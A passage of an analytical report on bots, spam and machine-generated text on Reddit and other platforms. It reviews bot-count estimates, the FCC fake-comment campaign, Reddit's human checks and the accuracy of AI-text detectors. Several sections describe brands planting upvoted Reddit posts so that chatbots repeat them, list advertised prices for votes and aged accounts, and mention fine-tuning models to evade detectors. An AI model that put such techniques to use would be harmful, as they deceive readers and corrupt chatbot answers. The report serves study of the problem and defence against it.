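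*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional tool that Reddit now offers moderators. It uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule, whereas AutoModerator mostly matches words and patterns. Moderators decide whether Rules Hub flags suspected violations or removes them. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026. The tool could save time on rules about insults or off-topic posts, where the evidence is in the text, but a rule against machine-generated text depends on who wrote the post, which often can't be determined from the wording.

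### Growing suspicion of genuine posts

In September 2026 the researcher Sarah Gilbert, who moderates r/AskHistorians, wrote that its moderators used to judge whether an answer came from an expert, and now they must also judge whether it came from a human (Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*). They had long removed jokes and short answers, because early comments collect the most votes and a good historical answer takes time to write. Machine-generated answers pose the same problem, since they are just as quick to post but look thorough.

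Users of the subreddit increasingly accuse each other of being bots or of using AI. According to Gilbert, the accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for years. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake. Users can appeal, but Gilbert has seen some withdraw from the community after a false accusation. She gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

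She adds that the accusations most often target people learning English and people with disabilities. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) collects similar stories, including those of an autistic professor falsely accused because of their emails and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. These are individual cases, but a plausible explanation is that unusually regular or formal writing resembles what readers expect from a machine.

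Those expectations vary from place to place. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had put on pages they suspected of containing machine-generated text, and surveyed students in Vermont. The students took a neutral, unemotional style as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Both groups were reacting to text that seemed wrong for its setting. The researchers did not test whether the tags were correct. Three editors had placed about 70 per cent of them, so the Wikipedia results may reflect their habits.

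Some students also read the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down rather than a claim about who wrote the text. A rise in accusations may therefore partly reflect a change in how people insult each other.

The subreddit r/RealOrAI makes it possible to check such judgments, though only for images, video and audio. Some users post an item whose origin they know and challenge others to guess whether it is real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the community's guesses with the answers for 285 such posts.

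| | Community guessed AI | Community guessed real |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated (119 posts) | 95 | 24 |
| Real (166 posts) | 55 | 111 |

The community was right 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 58 per cent it would have achieved by always guessing "real". It called a third of the real posts AI, and the odds of it making that mistake rose by about 16 per cent a month over the year or so of the study. At that rate, if a real post had a 25 per cent chance of being called AI, a similar post six months later would have a 45 per cent chance.

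Meanwhile, the community seemed to get better at recognising AI-generated posts, though that trend could be due to chance. The two trends roughly cancelled out, and although the paper's introduction says accuracy declined, its own test found no significant change overall. Members seem to have become more inclined to answer "AI" whatever they were looking at, which catches more AI-generated posts but also mislabels more genuine ones.

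Error rates like these would do more harm on an ordinary forum. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are machine-generated, and readers make errors at the same rates as those on r/RealOrAI. They would correctly accuse 40 posts and wrongly accuse about 315, so only one accusation in nine would be right. Readers would probably be less suspicious there, though, than on a subreddit where close to half of the test posts are AI-generated.

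The trend may also have arisen because users, who choose these posts to test the community, got better at finding real photographs that look fake. Misjudgments would then increase without any growth in suspicion. The results also do not directly show how people judge text. Members can look for the original of a photograph, although only 3.9 per cent of the comments that gave reasons mentioned such a check. A reader who doubts a comment usually has nothing comparable to look for.

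### Why testimony and measurements can disagree

Many members say their forum got worse, while several measurements of comments show little change. One possible reason is that members tire of a forum that stays the same. Suppose Ana joins a gardening forum that gets 20 questions a day, ten of them drawn at random from a stock of 100 common ones. On her first day, almost all the questions are new to her. After a month of reading everything, she has seen about 95 of the 100 common questions, so nearly half of each day's questions are repeats for her, even though the mix of questions on the forum has not changed.

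A woman whom Hwang and Foote interviewed about a pregnancy forum said she had not realised how often people asked the same questions until she had been there a while.

Weld's survey fits this explanation too. Newer Reddit users rated the quality of their communities 0.55 points higher than longer-standing users did, and their trustworthiness 0.74 points higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disappointed people tend to leave, since those who stay for years should be more satisfied than average. Longer-standing users may have grown tired of their communities, or they may correctly remember better ones. The survey can't show which, because it collected ratings at only one point in time.

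The departure of dissatisfied members biases testimony in the other direction. If 40 of a forum's 100 members think it has got worse and 30 of those leave, a later survey of the remaining 70 will find only 10 dissatisfied members, or 14 per cent instead of 40. The favourable reports from r/nosleep probably have some of this bias. Unprompted complaints overstate dissatisfaction, because contented members have little reason to post that nothing has changed.

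Another explanation is that members miss knowing each other. This probably matters less on Reddit than one might expect, since most of the people Hwang and Foote interviewed ignored usernames even where only a few dozen people posted. It may matter more on older forums and mailing lists, where regulars wrote to each other for years. Members may also miss having influence. One downvote can hide a bad comment in a thread with 20 voters but makes no visible difference in a thread with 20,000. In Weld's surveys, members generally rated their connection and influence lower than their sense of belonging or shared values.

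Members may also notice real losses that the measurements miss. When a historian stops answering questions after a false accusation, measures of score, length and toxicity can't include the answers that were never written. Readers can also value a human comment less because they doubt that a person wrote it. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) found that authenticity was the most prominent concern among users of such communities, and it cites research in which suspicion of automation lowered trust between people, whether or not anyone had used AI.

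Moderation can also hide a decline, because archives mostly lack removed comments. If a forum starts to receive far more bad comments and its moderators remove them all, researchers will see no change in the archive, but the moderators will notice the extra work.

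## Platform records and investigations of bots and spam

Platforms hold records that readers and moderators never see, such as the network address behind an account and the posts that a filter stopped. Prosecutors can also demand companies' emails and invoices. These sources show fairly well how people automate comments and what they pay for it, but are much less helpful for estimating how many automated comments go unnoticed.

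Automated posting can annoy people even without fake accounts or language models. On 12 April 1994, the Arizona lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel used a short program to advertise their help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 newsgroups. They posted a separate copy to each, so a reader who followed ten newsgroups saw the advertisement ten times. They signed it with their own names and later claimed it had earned them about $100,000. A Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, responded with a program that cancelled their messages.

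### Counting bots on Twitter

By the 2010s, people worried more about software that pretended to be a person. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9 to 15 per cent of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. They trained a classifier on 16,000 verified humans and about 15,000 bots that earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts. The classifier used 1,150 features, such as the number of digits in an account's name and the time between its tweets, to give each account a score from 0 to 1.

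Because bots change, the team also picked 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and, with four volunteers, judged by eye whether each was a bot. Two people judging the same account agreed 75 per cent of the time, against roughly 58 per cent expected by chance. The team then scored 14 million accounts that had tweeted at least once a day on average for three months from October 2015. A classifier trained only on the older bots flagged 9 per cent of them as bots, and classifiers trained only on the newly judged accounts flagged up to 15 per cent. Because these were all active accounts, the estimate does not cover occasional users.

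In the team's test data, the classifier wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the humans and missed 11 per cent of the bots. Such errors matter most when bots are rare. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, it would flag 89 bots and 135 humans. It would count 224 bots instead of 100, and three in five of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of bots and for a classifier that wrongly flags only 5 per cent of humans.

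| True share of bots | Flagged (15% of humans misjudged) | Correct flags | Flagged (5% of humans misjudged) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 24% | 9.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 22.4% | 40% | 13.4% | 66% |
| 20% | 29.8% | 60% | 21.8% | 82% |

At the published error rates, the classifier would have produced the upper estimate of 15 per cent even if Twitter had no bots. The error rate among ordinary accounts was probably lower, because the test data contained unusually many borderline cases. If it was 5 per cent, the published range corresponds to a true share of about 5 to 12 per cent. Varol and colleagues also mention that the people judging the accounts may have mistaken the most sophisticated bots for humans. In that case the classifier never learned to find those bots, and the estimates would be too low.

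The humans mistaken for bots included unusually active users, people who tweet in several languages and staff who share an organisation's account. These mistakes affect other research because many researchers remove suspected bots before they analyse a discussion. *Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter, includes a practical guide to doing so. If the detector makes these mistakes, the cleaned data will lack some of the most active participants.

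Varol's classifier developed into Botometer, a public tool that many later studies relied on. The thesis *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) cites work by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser showing that even cautious use of Botometer scores can misclassify many humans as bots and many bots as humans. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them.

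Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil looked for automated accounts run to manipulate public opinion, while Varol and colleagues counted any account controlled by software, including those that post news headlines. An account that automatically shares its owner's YouTube videos is a bot only by the second definition. Still, people cited the Twitter estimates mainly as evidence of manipulation, and the inspection suggests they are poor evidence for that.

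### The net neutrality consultation

If investigators can trace payments, they don't have to guess from an account's behaviour whether it is fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

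| Who produced the fake comments | Millions | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that a broadband industry campaign hired | 8.5 | For |
| A 19-year-old in California | 7.7 | Against |
| Unidentified | 1.6 | Against |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran the industry campaign. It spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Internal documents showed that it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

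The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) reports that they attracted people with prizes. For the fake comments, the lead generators copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed to join the campaign. One company copied details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

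One lead generator, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In agreements in 2021 and 2023, six companies accepted penalties totaling just over $5 million, more than the campaign had cost.

A 19-year-old student used automated software and made-up names to submit comments to the FCC, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Checking names against public records would therefore have exposed the student's comments, but not most of the industry's comments, which used real people's details.

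Fake comments made up about four-fifths of the total, with 9.3 million opposing repeal and 8.5 million supporting it. Few discussions on any platform are likely to have nearly as high a share. But people responding to a consultation send their comments to an agency and rarely read or answer each other's, so the fakes could distort the apparent balance of opinion without discouraging anyone from taking part in a discussion.

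In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argued in 2021 that investigators had detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make it possible to mass-produce comments that seem genuine. The 2017 figures show that it was already easy to produce fake comments in large numbers. Language models can word each one differently, which removes one of the most obvious signs of a mass campaign.

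### Reddit's checks for a human

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that permitted bots would carry an "App" label and that suspicious accounts might have to show that a person ran them. He promised that these checks would be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports his assurance that the company only wants to know whether a human runs an account, not who that person is.

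The lightest check uses a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action such as touching a phone. According to a March article on the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026), its main weakness is that it can show that a human acted but not that two accounts belong to different humans, so someone who runs 50 accounts could pass the check 50 times. Reddit is also considering services such as World ID, which uses biometric data to confirm that each user is a separate individual. The company prefers to ask for government identification only where the law requires it.

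These checks do not cover machine-generated text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "annoying" but part of how people will communicate, and left rules about it to each subreddit. A person who pastes in a chatbot's replies can still truthfully confirm that they are human. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that the AI-written accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/changemyview would also have passed.

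Many users supported the labels but feared false positives. One told Huffman's audience that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and that sending videos of herself had not restored it. Reddit has about 130 million visitors a day, so checking all of them with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly challenge 130,000 people.

Reddit also plans to count users' accusations as a signal, including comments that call another account a bot. PPC Land warns that people could abuse this to trigger checks on those with unpopular views. Gilbert has seen false accusations drive people away from r/AskHistorians, and under Reddit's plan such accusations could also count against the accused across the site.

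### What Reddit's filters catch

In March 2026, Huffman said that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, a rate that PPC Land describes as long-standing. On 16 June he said that it also blocks up to 23 million "spam views" and revokes nearly 2 million votes a day, according to PPC Land (2026). In July the company said that its automated systems, which now include language models, catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

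These numbers are small compared with the size of the platform. Users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to TorrentFreak, or about 12 million a day. Over 150 million of them were removed for various reasons, about 800,000 a day. The 25,000 a day caught as spam would be 0.2 per cent of what people posted and about 3 per cent of the removals.

Reddit must have estimated how many views the blocked posts would have received, since nobody saw them. The estimate comes to about 920 views per post, if the figures for views and posts cover the same material, and about one blocked view a day for every six visitors. If the average visitor looks at 20 posts and comments a day, the blocked spam would have made up less than 1 per cent of what people saw.

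Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, treats the number as a significant increase in fake activity. But Huffman had first given the figure only three weeks earlier, so there was no earlier one to compare it with. Even a real rise would be hard to interpret. If spammers submit 100 posts and a filter catches 80, readers can see 20. If spammers submit 200 the next year and the filter catches 150, the company can report almost twice as much blocked spam, even though readers can now see 50 spam posts.

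The amount of spam that readers still see is more informative, and Reddit claims it fell by 20 per cent. Engadget says this compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Hutchinson describes it as a fall over a year. Over either period, the figure doesn't show how large the problem is, because a fall from 10 to 8 per cent of views and a fall from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent are both falls of 20 per cent. Reddit also can't know how much spam its filters miss without finding some of it by other means.

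A 2018 case gives a rough idea of how much routine moderation can miss. Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. According to Novaknown, 282 of them had earned some karma, and moderation had already removed 145 of those, about half, before the investigation began. The other 662 had earned none, which suggests that most of the operation's accounts had little influence. Both Reddit's filters and the people trying to evade them have changed a great deal since then.

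Reddit has a commercial interest in all these numbers. It sells advertising and licenses its posts to AI companies as human conversation. The company looks vigilant when it reports many blocked views, but its product would be worth less if it reported missing many.

### Votes for sale and posts for chatbots

Some of the new spam on Reddit is aimed more at chatbots than at Reddit's own users. Brands plant posts praising their products in the hope that ChatGPT or Gemini will repeat them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content, and Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most often, because people have a reputation for speaking frankly there. Customers who would distrust an advertisement may trust a chatbot's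 summary of what "people on Reddit" recommend.

Sellers advertise what a planted post requires. Novaknown, a small news site, collected these prices on 2 November 2026.

| Item | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| Comment from an established account | $0.20 |
| Post from an account with at least 500 karma | $15 |
| New account | $0.093 |
| Account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |

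The site estimates that 20 upvotes, which cost 40 cents, lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. A planted comment with 20 upvotes would cost 60 cents in total. If each sale brings a profit of $20, the marketer breaks even when one in 33 such comments leads to a sale.

This changes the earlier argument that spam follows a forum's audience. If spammers want to reach a chatbot's users, the number of people who read the forum matters less. A subreddit with 300 members may contain the only thread about a rare kind of bicycle pump, and a chatbot may rely on that thread when asked about such pumps. Small specialised communities could therefore become more attractive targets, although none of these figures measures how often this happens.

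Moderators of small communities may also find such comments hard to spot. A planted recommendation can be polite, on topic and well written, and the bought votes give it a good score. Reddit has let users hide their posting history since 2025, and moderators told the company that bot farms were using this to conceal coordinated posting. One moderator proposed letting only accounts at least a year old hide their history, to make bot farming more expensive. At the advertised prices, an account from 2022 costs 46 cents more than a new one. The extra expense would hurt someone who loses thousands of accounts a month, but it would hardly matter to a brand that needs only three accounts.

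Advertised prices don't prove that the votes work. Reddit revokes nearly 2 million votes a day, which would be worth about $40,000 if buyers had paid 2 cents each. The trade dates back to at least 2017, when a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up Reddit's rankings. Novaknown infers that a "significant share" of what people read on Reddit probably wasn't written by the person it claims to be from. The prices show that deception is cheap, but they don't measure how common it is.

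### Figures from other platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 10.9 million accounts in 2025 that it associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People staff many such centres, so not all of these accounts are bots. Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people post in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1 per cent would be 200 million. Because the rate is a share of everything posted, it does not show what share of removals were mistakes.

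For some kinds of content, Meta publishes the share of views that go to posts that break its rules, which is more useful because it includes posts the filters missed. Violent and graphic content fell from about 0.19 per cent of views on Facebook to about 0.15 per cent in late 2025. The measure depends on reviewers judging a sample consistently, and Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trains them.

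YouTube initially reported that it removed 842.8 million comments between July and September 2023, over 9 million a day, and said that software flagged 99.5 per cent of them. The company later revised its data on removed comments because of bugs in its reporting system, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Outsiders had no way to detect the mistake themselves.

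Kevin Rose, the founder of Digg, a link-sharing site that was once Reddit's main rival, relaunched it with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. The two promised that AI would take over tedious moderation work. "No one dreams of spending their day hunting down spam," Ohanian said in a statement quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. The site shut down in March 2026 because it could not control the bots overrunning it, according to a TechCrunch story that appears in poweredbyai.app's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026).

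A new site is especially vulnerable to bots. Ten thousand bots would be a tiny number beside Reddit's 130 million daily visitors, but on a site with 20,000 human users they would make up a third of the accounts. Digg may also have attracted spammers early because its name was famous long before it had many new members. A failing company may prefer to blame bots rather than a shortage of users. Either problem can also cause the other, since people leave a site full of spam, and a site with few people has fewer to report it. Digg is therefore good evidence that bots can overwhelm a young community, but weak evidence about large, established ones.

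### Is the internet dead?

The "dead internet theory" holds that bots and the material they produce have largely replaced people online. It spread from a 2021 post on a small web forum. The post's author also suspected that the government was deliberately trying to manipulate the public. Most people who use the phrase now mean only that much of what they read seems fake.

They often cite figures for web traffic. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) mentions a projection that bot traffic will overtake human traffic. The projection comes from Cloudflare, which sells tools to protect websites from bots and so also benefits from concern about them. More importantly, many of these bots only read. Search engines use them to index pages, and chatbots use them to look things up. A chatbot that opens 40 pages to answer one question adds 40 visits to the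 traffic count without posting a comment.

A day on an invented forum shows how far apart the different measures can be.

| Quantity | Total | Due to bots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page requests | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| Active accounts | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| Comments posted | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Views of comments by people | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

Bots make most of the page requests here, but only one in 200 of the comments people see comes from a bot, because moderators remove most of the spam early and nobody upvotes the rest. Bought votes could raise that share. If 20 of the 500 bot comments reached the top of busy threads and got 10,000 views each, bots would write about 10 per cent of the comments people read, even though they would still write only 5 per cent of all comments.

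Real data on accounts also suggest that bots can be numerous without being prominent. Varol and colleagues found that most followers of Twitter bots were other bots. People sometimes retweeted the bots but rarely mentioned them directly. Two-thirds of the Russian accounts on Reddit had earned no karma. But people are more likely to follow, answer and upvote a bot they take for a person, and researchers and filters are most likely to miss those bots.

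None of these records shows that bots write most of what people read on a large forum. The spam that Reddit catches is a fraction of a per cent of all its posts and comments, so if bots wrote most of the content, its filters would have to miss hundreds of bot comments for each one they catch. That seems unlikely for crude spam but is harder to rule out for fluent text from accounts that behave normally.

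Having reviewers judge a random sample of the comments people saw, as Meta does to measure violent content, would give a better answer. But the method is harder to apply to fake comments than to violent pictures, because a good fake contains no visible sign of who or what wrote it.

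## How much discussion is machine-written, and whether people post less

Readers often fail to recognise machine-generated text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3 per cent of human-written LinkedIn posts but only 43.0 per cent of posts altered by a language model. Large-scale estimates therefore rely on text detectors, which work fairly well on long posts but badly on ordinary comments. These estimates suggest that machine-generated text makes up a small share of longer comments on Reddit but a large share of posts on LinkedIn and Medium. People have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, but not on Reddit.

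### How a text detector works

A language model writes by estimating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. Chatbots pick likely words more often than people do. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, used this habit to build a detector. A small language model reads the text and calculates, at each point, how probable the actual next word was. The detector then gives the whole text a score:

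d = (L − μ) / σ

L is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that L would have if the writer had drawn each word at random from the model's probabilities.

In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a text begins with "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37 as the next word, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If 28 rarer words share the remaining 0.28 equally, the expected log probability is −2.2. "Joe" has a log probability of −1.0, so it adds 1.2 to the top of the formula, while any of the rarer words has −4.6 and subtracts 2.4.

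People write "President Joe" too, so one word is weak evidence that a machine wrote a text, but a slight preference for likely words throughout a long text is stronger evidence. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-generated passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human stories, the detector caught 87 per cent of ChatGPT's. Catching 89 per cent of the stories by GPT-4, a stronger model, required a cutoff that wrongly flagged up to 10 per cent of human ones.

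This method works poorly on short comments because L − μ grows in proportion to the number of words, while σ grows only with its square root. The score of a machine-generated text therefore rises with the square root of its length. If a text of 225 tokens (words or pieces of words) scores 3 on average, a text of 25 tokens in the same style scores only 1. Human texts score about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. The table shows what a detector would catch under these assumptions if its cutoff wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts.

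| Length in tokens | Average score of machine text | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% |
| 225 | 3 | 75% |
| 400 | 4 | 95% |

If one comment in 20 is machine-generated, then among comments flagged as machine-generated, people wrote about one in five of those that are 225 tokens long and two in three of those that are 25 tokens long.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested detectors on text written for Reddit. They had each of four language models write about 300 posts and 300 comments, and compared these with posts and comments people wrote before ChatGPT. The table gives the probability that the detector scores a random machine-generated text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing would give 0.50. Binoculars is a second detector, which compares the predictions of two language models.

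| Author of the text | Posts, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Fast-DetectGPT did barely better than guessing on comments by GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models. Ibrahim and Zaki had asked for comments of 120 to 300 words, which is long for Reddit, so the shortness of comments is only part of the problem. Another part may be that the detector is not given the post that a comment answers, so a word that is predictable from the post can look improbable.

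Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine-generated text. People can also make text harder to detect by training a model further on real social media posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that ordinary models wrote tweets that were too long and had too many hashtags, while models with this extra training wrote more like people.

False alarms are also more common for some groups of writers than others. Bao and colleagues warn that detectors like theirs may wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* ran an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by users who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5 per cent of other users' posts. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been machine-generated.

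### Machine-generated comments on Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, the most detailed study of Reddit, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38.1 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024 in 51 of the 1,000 subreddits with the most subscribers. They kept only the 9.0 million comments with at least 250 tokens because detectors fail on short texts. They counted a comment as machine-generated only if Fast-DetectGPT gave an estimated probability of at least 99 per cent. The table shows the highest monthly share of machine-generated comments in each of their five groups of subreddits.

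| Type of subreddit | Highest monthly share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 6.3% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics, September 2023 |
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny, May 2023 |

These are the extremes among more than 1,800 combinations of subreddit and month. La Cava and colleagues describe machine-generated text as only marginally present overall. It was rare even in some subreddits where people ask for support, such as r/SuicideWatch. In most subreddits, the share rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and was fairly stable from late 2023.

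The researchers call their estimate very conservative, and lowering the cutoff from 99 to 95 per cent doubles it. But a lower cutoff also flags more human comments, so the doubling does not show how much machine-generated text the stricter cutoff missed. The study also excludes shorter comments, which make up three quarters of the original collection. People may use chatbots less for a one-line joke than for a long answer, so the machine-written share of all comments may be lower than the share of longer ones.

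The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is the least reliable. The detector flagged comments there months before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers read some of them, they found missing punctuation and a lot of repetition, and concluded that early text generators had probably written them. A simpler explanation is that teenagers typed or pasted the same words over and over. The detector flags text in which the next word is easy to predict, and repetition makes it so. Few chatbot answers are as repetitive as the flagged posts in the identity group, which includes r/teenagers. Gzip compressed those posts to about a tenth of their size on average, compared with between a quarter and a third for other posts.

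The same doubt applies to the highest share among posts, 7.5 per cent in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, because ChatGPT was available for only the final month of that quarter.

About 2 per cent of active users wrote all of the flagged comments. After the initial surge, the detector flagged roughly a fifth of what these users wrote. If they wrote as much as the average user, it flagged about 0.4 per cent of all long comments. La Cava and colleagues conclude that a small, persistent group relies on language models for much of its writing.

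However, the same two figures could arise without any such group. If every user wrote five long comments and the detector flagged 0.4 per cent of all comments at random, about 2 per cent of users would have a flagged comment, and it would make up a fifth of their output. Showing that a few people post most of the machine-generated text would require following the same accounts over time.

### Medium, Quora, LinkedIn and X

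*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared Reddit with Medium, a site for articles and blogs, and Quora, a question-and-answer site. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector and applied it to about 2.4 million texts of at least 150 characters. The table shows the share it flagged as AI-generated.

| Platform | Before ChatGPT | Highest month | Latest months |
|---|---|---|---|
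| Medium articles | about 1.8% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 37.0% (October 2024) |
| Quora answers | about 2% | 39.0% (August 2023) | about 20% (autumn 2024) |
| Reddit comments | about 1.3% | 2.95% (between March 2023 and July 2024) | 2.5% (July 2024) |

Almost all the text flagged as machine-generated before ChatGPT was probably flagged in error. The pre-ChatGPT figure is small compared with the final figure on Medium, but about half of it on Reddit. Because the Reddit figure rose by only about 1.1 percentage points, La Cava and colleagues are misleading when they cite this study as finding that 2.5 per cent of Reddit comments were machine-generated.

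Sun and colleagues also define machine-generated text broadly. In the detector's training data, they labelled human posts polished by a language model as machine-generated. The 37 per cent may therefore include articles that people wrote themselves and then asked a chatbot to tidy.

On Quora, the share of machine-generated text fell by almost half from its peak. Sun and colleagues suggest that the share rose because Quora launched its own chatbot service, Poe, and fell because many users lost interest in it. They did not test this, and the measured share may instead have fallen because newer models became harder to detect. If the fall is real, it shows that machine-generated text does not necessarily keep spreading.

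The widest recent comparison comes from Pangram, which sells a text detector. In April 2026 it launched a browser extension that labels posts as people scroll, according to PPC Land. Users who agreed to share their results provided data on about a million posts, according to 404 Media, which discloses that Pangram used to advertise on its site. The Decoder reproduces the shares of posts that Pangram classed as fully machine-generated between April and June 2026.

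| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 9% | 29% |
| Substack (newsletters) | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Pangram profits from concern about machine-generated text, and people who install a detector are not typical readers. The data cover posts that appeared in those people's feeds, which may differ from what everyone posts. The company says its detector wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of human-written texts. If that is right, nearly all of the flagged posts are machine-generated, and the true shares may be higher because the detector misses some.

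*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate for LinkedIn. The study analysed 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It used EditLens, a free detector that Pangram had helped to develop, so the study is only partly independent of Pangram. EditLens sorts texts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated, and classed 23.2 per cent of the posts as AI-generated.

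Wu and colleagues also ran it on LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and it put 6.6 per cent of those in the same class. Nearly all of them must be errors. If the error rate stayed the same and the detector caught every machine-generated post, the true share in the recent sample would be

(23.2 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6) = 18 per cent.

The share of machine-written text would be higher if the detector missed some. Pangram used a different detector for its browser extension, so EditLens's error rate doesn't disprove the 0.01 per cent that the company claims. But EditLens's rate does show the value of testing a detector on old posts from the same site.

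The middle classes are harder to interpret. EditLens put only 41.9 per cent of the old posts in the human-written class, even though people had written practically all of them. So although it put only 15.3 per cent of the recent posts in that class, AI was not necessarily involved in writing the other 85 per cent.

PPC Land reports a much higher figure from another detector vendor, which classed more than half of LinkedIn posts as "likely AI". The vendor applied that label to posts of at least 100 words that its software rated at least 50 per cent likely to be machine-generated. Estimates for LinkedIn therefore range from about a fifth to over half, depending on post length, the cutoff and whether edited text counts.

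The web as a whole seems to contain less machine-generated text than LinkedIn. The Pew Research Center, which does not sell detectors, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2 per cent five years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the sampled pages were published before ChatGPT's release, and among those published since, the share was more than a third.

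Apart from the two Reddit studies, these figures mostly describe posts and articles rather than comments. LinkedIn told Fortune that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day but, like Reddit's spam figures, this does not show how many get through.

### Votes for machine-generated text

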